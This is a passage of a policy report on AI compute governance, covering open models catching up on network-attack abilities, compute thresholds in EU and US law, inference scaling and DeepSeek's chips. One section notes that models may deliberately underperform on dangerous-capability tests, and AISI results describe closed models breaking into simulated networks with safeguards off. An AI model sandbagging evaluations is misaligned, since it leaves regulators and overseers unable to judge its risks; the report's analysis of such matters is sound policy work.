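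Kimi K3 is far too big for a home computer. If the ability follows the 6-to-12-month lag that Epoch AI measured for models on a single gaming card, it would reach such a card between October 2026 and April 2027. But that lag was measured mostly on question-and-answer tests, and long attacks are more demanding. A second estimate uses model size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and a gaming card can hold about 25 to 40 billion, so the model would have to shrink by a factor of 70 to 112. If the size needed for the ability fell tenfold a year, as Puri found for a modest benchmark score, this would take about two years.

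| Stage | Date | Time since the first closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model completes the attack | April 2026 | None |
| Open-weight model completes it | July 2026 | About 16 weeks |
| A gaming card can run such a model, using Epoch AI's lag | October 2026 to April 2027 | 6 to 12 months |
| The same, using Puri's rate of shrinkage | Mid-2028 | A little over 2 years |

The second date matters more than the last two for most attackers because they can rent servers. AISI estimated that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an earlier and weaker open model. Running a model at home mainly helps attackers avoid a hosting company that might notice what they are doing.

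Sixteen weeks is enough for some software makers to find and repair flaws in their own products. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of organisations, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, to do this. Ee and Kraprayoon would also work through cloud companies and firms that run security for others, since one improvement there can protect many customers. A government that had prepared could put water, energy and communications first.

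Hospitals and local utilities need more time. They often use old systems that are hard to switch off for updates, and few can match what banks pay security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on patching tools for hospitals, which one team will test on digital copies of hospital systems. They also suggest sending engineers to install new tools at organisations that can't do it themselves. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that Congress fund work by local utilities, small businesses and open-source developers. Such programmes might make a difference within a year or two if the money came quickly. Training enough skilled people could take longer, and computers with hardware flaws can stay in use for decades. For those computers, backup power and practised recovery plans are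 more realistic than a complete repair.

The organisations with the weakest networks are therefore the most exposed to the ability that Kimi K3 demonstrated, and are likely to be among the last to get help. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote that the risks of AI began to materialise in October, when a flood of serious software flaws was disclosed. Security teams were strained, though he took their efforts as a sign that the system was working. He expected the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

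Meanwhile, frontier models had become more capable. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models could break into a better-protected simulated network where AISI had not planted a way in. With their safeguards switched off, they succeeded in every completed run. If open models catch up in the six to seven months that Barry measured, people will be able to download a model with this ability by the middle of 2027.

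## Training-compute thresholds and the argument that compute is a weakening proxy for risk

Laws that set thresholds by the number of operations used in training are the part of compute governance most exposed to falling training costs. Chip controls still limit buyers somewhat when training gets cheaper, but a dangerous model may no longer need enough compute to reach a legal threshold. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments had just adopted were likely to fail, and that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Lawmakers still kept using thresholds. The European Union and California each have one in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

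### How a threshold works

A developer can count the operations in a training run in two ways. One starts from the model's design. An ordinary language model needs about six operations for each weight and each token of training text, so a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their actual speed and the training time. At 40% of their rated speed, 20,000 A100 chips would do the same amount of work in about 167 days. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests that regulators compare the two figures to check what a developer has reported.

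It is less clear which operations should count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates include only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and later tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pre-training alone. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and other companies often fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting every version would be a lot of work for little benefit. Their case is weaker now that developers rely much more on post-training. A year after Heim and Koessler's proposal, Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, recommended counting everything that directly changes the weights of the released model, with specific exceptions.

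Distilled models need a separate rule because a small model can get much of its ability from a larger one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train the original model towards the distilled model's training-compute total. This rule is easiest to apply when a company distils its own model and knows how much compute the original took.

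Developers reserve chips long before a large run begins, so they can tell early whether it will cross a threshold. A company in the EU has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model has crossed the threshold or the company expects it to. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that this requirement can apply while the company is still planning the run.

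### The laws and their status

The US executive order of October 2023 was the first measure to use a training threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government about planned runs, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of any safety tests. The order did not require tests, but a company with no results to share would have looked irresponsible. By July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above the main threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

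Two compute thresholds apply under the EU's AI Act. According to European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video, unless it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

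A provider can try to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. One sign of wide reach is having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed rules for some high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead.

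In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them, undergo annual audits and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning whether a law should regulate models by their cost and compute rather than their actual risks. He then convened a group of experts, and in 2025 the state passed SB 53, which kept a threshold of 10^26 operations but requires much less. Developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law, which took effect in January 2026, also protects employees who report dangers.

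New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers above the threshold that also have revenue over $500 million must register and publish a safety framework. The law covers catastrophes, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state opened registration on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which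 takes effect in 2027.

| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | Notify the government and share test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
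| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of the American laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of California's disclosures. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks and emergency shutdown. The federal government would probably oppose any binding rule, since a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

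### How a fixed number drifts

A dangerous ability that first took 10^26 operations to train will eventually take less than 10^25. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year, this happens after

t = log 10 ÷ log a years

This takes about 2.1 years at threefold a year, one year at tenfold, and only about five years even at 1.57-fold, the lowest of the main estimates. After that, a model with this ability could be trained with too little compute to trigger the EU's presumption or meet the American thresholds.

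A threshold set just below the frontier can stop covering models as capable as today's best in less than a year. GPT-4, for example, was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, only twice the European threshold. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, someone could have trained an equally good model below the threshold about eight months later.

Meanwhile, growing budgets are bringing other models over the same threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler named four models known or thought to have crossed 10^25 operations and suspected there were a handful more. Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, used fifty times that much compute, so a developer can now cross the European threshold with a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, 1/250 of the new maximum will be enough. Cheaper hardware also brings more models over the threshold. If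 operations per dollar double roughly every two years, a run of 10^25 operations that cost about $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026.

Forecasts summarised by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, likewise suggest that by 2028 a fixed threshold would cover far more models than one that rises with the largest training run.

A fixed threshold therefore errs in both directions, and changing it fixes one problem but worsens the other. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 10^23 after three years to keep covering the same capabilities. The Commission's definition of a general-purpose model begins at that level. Such a run cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so university groups could have to prepare reports designed for companies like OpenAI.

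### Hooker's objections

Hooker argued that none of the policies explained why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. When she wrote, no deployed model was known to have crossed the American threshold. Researchers had found that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these problems appear far below either threshold. Since the thresholds were above nearly every existing model, they could only be a precaution against abilities that nobody had seen yet. She wanted governments to say which abilities they were worried about, so that scientists could check whether a threshold was likely to catch the models that had them.

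She also doubted that more compute reliably makes a better model. Falcon, an open model with 180 billion weights, did worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. Aya 23, also with 8 billion weights, beat BLOOM, which was more than twenty times its size. On a public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model's size is not the same as its training compute. Training a small model on an enormous amount of text can take more operations than training a larger one on little text. The small models that outperformed larger ones were also newer, so they had better methods and data. Mertens and colleagues later found that compute still accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Hooker's examples show that a large training run does not guarantee a capable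 model, but not that developers can reach the frontier with a small run.

Her argument that better data can replace compute has held up better. In Patel and Han's later experiments, data improvements cut the compute needed 12-fold. A threshold based on operations does not account for such improvements.

Much of what users value in a model also comes after pre-training. A developer can teach it to follow instructions, let it use software tools, connect it to a database or give it enough working memory to read whole books at once. These changes add little or no training compute, but some improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, twice the American threshold. Post-training can make a model safer too, but two models trained with the same amount of compute have the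 same legal status even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

Specialised models complicate thresholds further because different fields need very different amounts of compute. The executive order tried to address this with its lower threshold for biology. By the time Hooker wrote, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded that threshold about sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of it, although none seemed much more dangerous than earlier models. Galactica, a general science model, could also work with biological sequences, but the lower threshold would probably not have applied because the model had not learned primarily from them. Thresholds may even penalise useful features such as support for many languages. Each extra language takes more compute to learn, so a developer who serves many languages could cross a threshold sooner than one who serves only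 English speakers.

To set a good threshold, policymakers would need to know roughly how much compute produces a dangerous ability, and Hooker thought such forecasts had a poor record. Scaling laws predict loss rather than abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models because each data point requires a whole training run. Skill at writing code has improved quite predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities have not. Policymakers need the hardest kind of forecast, one that covers several years and models much larger than any yet trained.

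Finally, she found the legal definitions too loose because they did not specify whether to count every part of a mixture-of-experts model, or how to treat a product that combines several models. Several smaller models with access to tools might do more than a single large one while each stayed below the threshold. Cohere built on her paper in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that distinguishes the gap between compute and capability from the gap between capability and risk. Cohere trains language models, so it has a commercial interest in what the rules cover.

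### A filter followed by tests

Heim and Koessler also think compute is a very crude measure of risk, but this worries them less than it worries Hooker because they want the threshold to be only a first filter. They argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties it should trigger. If tests show that a model is harmless, the developer should be able to drop any precautions it took in the meantime.

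Regulators in other fields also use simple numerical thresholds. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts some assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, but does not treat every such platform as harmful.

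This is a good answer to the objection that large models are not always dangerous, because a false alarm costs the developer only some testing, which is little compared with a training run worth tens of millions of dollars. It also partly answers the complaint about forecasting, since uncertainty about larger models is a reason to examine them. It does not explain why the threshold should be exactly 10^26, but a filter can work without a precise scientific boundary as long as regulators are willing to move the threshold.

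Loose definitions can also be fixed, and the Commission's later guidelines dealt with some of them. Heim and Koessler thought that small differences in how compute was counted hardly mattered when the largest training runs were growing fourfold a year.

The reply does much less to address dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't trigger tests of those models. Better data, distillation and post-training all make such models more likely. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a less useful signal gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They also left specialised models largely to other rules. Biological design tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover very many developers.

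*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defends compute thresholds by considering the alternative. Without a threshold, a government looking for dangerous models would have to require tests of every new model. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not, and most of the tests would be on models that obviously posed no serious danger. The article sets aside whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run. It defends them as a way to notice when a dangerous ability first appears, which leaves open how to deal with cheaper models that later reproduce it.

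By 2025 Heim had moved somewhat closer to Hooker's view. Erben and colleagues wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, partly because developers were using more compute after pre-training and more data generated by other models. They still considered compute the best measure available before release, but they recommended using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because algorithmic progress makes it increasingly difficult to track a particular level of capability with compute. In Toner's terms, the threshold would target the frontier rather than a fixed level of capability.

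### Moving the line or measuring something else

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to do this when necessary, in response to better algorithms or "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the second reason may rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach a threshold, but it does not change what a model trained with a given number of operations can do. They would also consider how well society can defend itself. If hospitals and power companies were better prepared, a threshold could reasonably be higher.

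*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. That makes sense for a rule meant to cover only frontier models, but it would not address the efficient models that already fall below the current threshold.

A threshold could also move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the largest training run to date. If that run is Grok 4's, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the European and American thresholds. Such a rule keeps the number of covered models fairly steady, but it depends on someone knowing the size of the largest run, which companies increasingly keep secret. Today's frontier models would also drop out of coverage as larger ones appear, whether or not society has learned to cope with the older ones.

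Hooker proposes examining the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with measures such as tests of biological knowledge. She bases the idea on the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income and so rises as people get richer. The ranking would catch some efficient models that a compute threshold misses. But regulators would need scores for all the models before they could rank them, which brings back part of the testing burden that a filter is meant to avoid. The number of models covered would also depend on how many are ranked. A 5% rule would cover 50 models out of 1,000, and if developers released another 1,000 small ones, it would cover 100, even if nothing had changed at the frontier.

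Tests for dangerous abilities measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does, but they are a poor replacement for compute as the first filter. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answers, and a test can miss an ability that the model has. Developers can choose tests that make a model look safer or train it to do badly on them, and some models may underperform deliberately. Training compute is harder to manipulate, so Heim and Koessler reserve tests for the second stage.

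A threshold could also be set in "effective compute", the amount of compute that an older method would have needed to produce the same performance. If today's methods are ten times more efficient than those of a chosen base year, a run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26. This would in principle keep the threshold tied to a level of performance as methods improve, but researchers disagree widely about how to measure efficiency and how fast it improves. Regulators would also need details of training methods that companies have strong reasons to keep secret. Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation for now.

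Some proposals also consider the developer's spending. Versions of SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold or with a test of whether a model was as capable as one above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this a fudge, though perhaps a necessary one. A cost threshold protects small developers well, because cheaper chips never bring someone with a tiny budget into its scope. For a fixed capability, however, it weakens even faster than a compute threshold, because better hardware and better algorithms both lower the cost of training. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves at its usual rate, the cost of a given capability falls tenfold in 1.6 years, compared with 2.1 years for the compute it needs.

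California and New York instead use revenue to decide which companies above the compute threshold have the heaviest duties. This spares newcomers and places the duties on companies that can afford them. But a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers may train a frontier model while earning less than $500 million a year, which would exempt it from those duties. New York would still require it to report incidents, but not to publish a safety framework.

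Newsom's expert group considered these choices in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. It described thresholds as imperfect but necessary and advised lawmakers to decide what they wanted a rule to achieve before choosing what to measure. The group thought training compute was the most attractive cost-based measure, but that for most purposes it worked best combined with other measures, such as a model's effects once it is in use. It was generally sceptical of thresholds based on company size. It also wanted laws to include a way to replace the measure itself, in case changing the number was not enough.

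State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 53, said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that his amendments drew on the group's recommendations. Their influence is clearest in the law's emphasis on disclosure. The law's threshold is more conventional, using a fixed number of operations and a revenue test that the report gave lawmakers reason to doubt.

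CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, makes a more basic objection. It argues that a single compute threshold departed from the AI Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and focused on how people use AI. That argument leads back to rules on use, which Sastry and colleagues thought necessary but too weak for the worst cases.

### Checking what developers report

All of these laws depend on developers to report their own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is right or that a company has declared every large training run. The EU can demand information and evaluate a model, but an evaluation measures the model's capabilities and can't establish how many operations were used to train it.

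Cloud companies could provide a partial check. They already keep billing records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of electricity and network use, and did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Those tests did not include customers trying to disguise their work, and cloud billing records don't cover developers who own their chips.

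Compute thresholds are harder to check when a developer spreads a training run across several sites or providers. Each provider may see only its own share of the compute, and could report it accurately without having reason to think the customer had crossed a threshold. Regulators would have to combine records from different companies, and often from different countries, which no government yet does routinely.

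This matters less for the largest models. Transformer's article argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, because it would have a good chance of getting caught. Hundreds of employees may know how large the run was, which is one reason Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their ways of checking. The argument gets weaker as costs fall, because a run that costs a few million dollars involves fewer people and leaves fewer traces. A small developer outside the EU and the United States may also not report to any regulator.

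## Inference compute, DeepSeek and the turn to total computing capacity

In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 exposed another weakness of training-compute thresholds. The model did better on hard maths problems the longer it worked on each one, so part of its ability came from computing done after training. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched o1 on maths with a model trained using about a third of the compute specified in the European threshold. Both models made the size of a single training run a poorer guide to what a developer could do, and drew attention to the total number of chips a developer had.

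### How longer computation improves answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes roughly two operations for every weight in use. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so a 500-token reply takes about 4 × 10^13 operations. If the model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, in which it can try steps, check them and start again, the reply takes about sixty times as many operations with the same weights.

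Developers can also run a model several times on the same question and take the most common answer. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school maths competition, with one answer per question. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised its score to 86.7%.

Models make good use of extra tokens only if training has prepared them to. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company did this with reinforcement learning. It started from the pre-trained version of its V3 model and set it maths, coding and logic questions whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the software gave each answer a reward, r, and compared it with the rest of the group:

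advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero how to reason, but as training went on, its answers grew longer and more often included checks of its own work. Its AIME score was 15.6% at the start of training.

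Longer reasoning helps with some tasks far more than others. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about twice V3's 39.2%, but on a test of short factual questions it scored 30.1%, compared with V3's 24.9%. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects extra inference to help most where a computer can check the solution or a person would need a long time to find one.

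### Training that happens outside the main run

Reinforcement learning requires a lot of inference, because the model has to write the answers it learns from. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training. DeepSeek then had a later version write more solutions, discarded the wrong ones, and used about 600,000 of the rest to train R1. Developers call training data written by a model synthetic data.

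Ord describes how a company could repeat this process to build ever stronger models. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead and choose better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, then ran the search again with the improved network. If language models can improve in the same way, inference compute will help produce the next model as well as serve customers.

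The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total, but that may make little difference. R1's reinforcement learning and data generation took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.788 million that training V3 took.

### What inference does to a training threshold

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, measured in powers of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

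Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations.

The 0.7 is a midpoint of the range in the research Ord cites, where ten times more inference was often worth between three and ten times more training compute. At the low end, this model would only reach the equivalent of 10^26. Many methods also reach a plateau beyond which more inference adds nothing. Ord thought the plateaus were rising quickly, since OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini.

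Counting inference compute toward the legal threshold would not work well, because users decide how long to run a model, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 for most models and using a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long inference. The lower threshold would cover R1, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training make a model subject to it.

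In September 2026, *Beyond Training* compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory frontier AI code, and found that none attached a duty to inference. Developers covered by the EU's rules have duties after release, such as reporting incidents, but the amount of inference does not trigger these duties. The laws in California and New York, which the paper did not cover, also base their triggers on the number of operations used in training.

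The survey rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference:

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic technology already in commercial use | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, limiting usage, filtering outputs, suspending access |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Secure hardware that confirms how an answer was produced |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer |
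| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The fifteen are less ready for regulators to use than the rating suggests. Cloud companies already count tokens to bill for them, but a dishonest company could report false figures. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that runs models on its own machines, and those that depend on a cloud provider don't work against someone running an open-weight model at home. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. One researcher assigned the ratings. A second checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

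### Why longer inference makes chips more valuable

In a ChinaTalk interview from around the end of 2024, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim gave the example of a reply that takes ten seconds instead of one. The chips producing it are unavailable to other users for ten times as long, so a company could serve about a tenth as many people with the same chips. Ord makes the same point about a newly trained model. If reaching some ability takes a hundred times more inference, the developer can run only 1% as many copies.

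Total computing capacity matters much less to someone who needs one good answer. AISI estimated that an attempted network attack would cost $46, even with a budget of 100 million tokens. But a company that wants to serve millions of customers, or a state that wants millions of AI agents, needs a very large number of chips. Long inference therefore weakens rules that count only training operations, but it gives governments another reason to care who owns the chips.

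Inference may already use most of the industry's compute. Heim and Huang wrote in January 2025 that AI companies typically used 60–80% of their compute for deployment, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a 4:1 ratio of inference to training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was lower, at about half.

### What DeepSeek achieved

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total weights. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data.

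R1 followed on 20 January 2025. By DeepSeek's figures, it was level with o1 on the AIME, where OpenAI had reported 79.2% for o1. It was somewhat behind on hard science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and far behind on short factual ones (30.1% against 47%). DeepSeek published the weights and charged users about 4% of OpenAI's price, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. A week after the release, the Nasdaq fell by more than 3% in a day.

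### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the alarm came from the reported cost of training V3, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure covered pre-training, extra training on long texts and a small amount of post-training. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and test runs, and Heim and Huang add that it left out staff, data and infrastructure. V3's post-training used the outputs of an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for that stage are too few to include making that model. R1 added $294,000 at the same assumed price, again excluding preliminary experiments.

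SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that backs it, which also used them for trading. The $5.6 million is closer to what another company would pay to repeat the final training run if it already had the design, the data and the engineers.

The figure is believable as the cost of one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to estimate that V3 needed 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The figure also fits the long-run trend. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, matching GPT-4 when V3 came out 21 months later would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 operations instead of 2 × 10^25. V3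 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably ahead of that trend, but by much less than comparisons with American companies' total spending suggested.

### Which chips DeepSeek used

| Nvidia chip | Sales to China | DeepSeek's use |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Legal until October 2022 | A cluster of 10,000, and early experiments for R1 |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | Training V3 on 2,048 chips and R1 on 512 |
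| H100 | Barred since October 2022 | About 10,000, in SemiAnalysis' estimate |
| H20 | Still legal in January 2025 | Many on order, according to SemiAnalysis |

Nvidia designed the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, to comply with the first American export controls. The Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to bar the chip, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. DeepSeek could therefore have bought its H800s legally before the ban and kept using them afterwards. The H100s would be harder to explain if they were in China. Estimates of how many H800s DeepSeek has also vary, from SemiAnalysis' 10,000 to the 50,000 that Heim and Huang cite from other reports.

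### Did DeepSeek prove that the controls had failed?

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 29 January 2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. A shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek's engineers to find more efficient methods, which engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to look for. China would still have those methods if it later made its own advanced chips. Chinese companies could also buy chips on the black market or rent them abroad. The article therefore recommended that the United States rely on domestic investment and innovation-friendly regulation instead of trying to hold China back. The argument was conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

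Lin and Heim replied that the controls had not had time to work. DeepSeek had built its A100 cluster before the controls began and trained V3 on a chip that the first rules did not cover. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to replace their older chips, or if new models needed 100,000 chips at once.

Heim and Huang also pointed to the performance effect, since companies with far more hardware could use DeepSeek's methods too. Rhodium Group expected developers outside China to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and build larger models rather than cut their compute budgets.

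Lin and Heim doubted that a scarcity of chips helps research overall. If it did, start-ups with few chips would lead the industry. Finding an efficient method takes many experiments, most of which fail, and DeepSeek had an unusually large cluster for running them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said before R1 came out, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

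Brookings was probably right that the chip shortage influenced what DeepSeek worked on. Having chips compute while they exchange data is especially useful on an H800, whose connections to other chips are slow. But this influence does not show that DeepSeek did better than it would have with more chips. The controls could encourage efficiency and still slow China down. They would backfire only if the extra efficiency outweighed the lost hardware.

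Venkat Somala thought in *Ban the H20* (2025) that the growing importance of inference favoured China. To write each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights and its record of earlier tokens from memory, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. The H20 was much slower than an H100 at arithmetic but had more and faster memory. Older chips in small, scattered clusters could also run models, even if they were poorly suited to training. Somala calculated that if China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but ran models thirty times more efficiently, it could do twice as much inference.

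That calculation is weak because it rests on the difference between the prices of R1 and o1. OpenAI may have had a larger profit margin, and American companies could copy the methods DeepSeek had published. Somala's point about memory is sounder, and it was a reason to restrict chips like the H20 as well as the chips best suited to training.

### What happened next

China was not obviously short of chips around the end of 2024. In the ChinaTalk interview, the historian Chris Miller noted that renting chips was reportedly cheaper there than in the United States, and that most large Chinese technology companies were not increasing their investment as quickly as American ones.

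Signs of a shortage were clearer by 2026. DeepSeek planned to double the price of its V4 model at peak hours from July, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026). In November it restricted some long conversations, citing limited capacity, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Amanda Liang's *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026) found that advanced computing was scarce across China while some less advanced capacity stood idle. Incompatible software and poor coordination made the idle capacity hard to use, so scattered chips were less of an advantage than Somala had hoped.

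Liang Wenfeng still blamed mainly limited computing power for China's lag behind the United States, which he put at 6 to 18 months, according to Levi Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026). Liang has a commercial interest in blaming chips instead of his own researchers, and rationing can also happen when demand grows faster than any company can build capacity. American AI services have had similar problems with far more chips. Even so, the evidence supports Heim and his colleagues' prediction that shortages would limit deployment.

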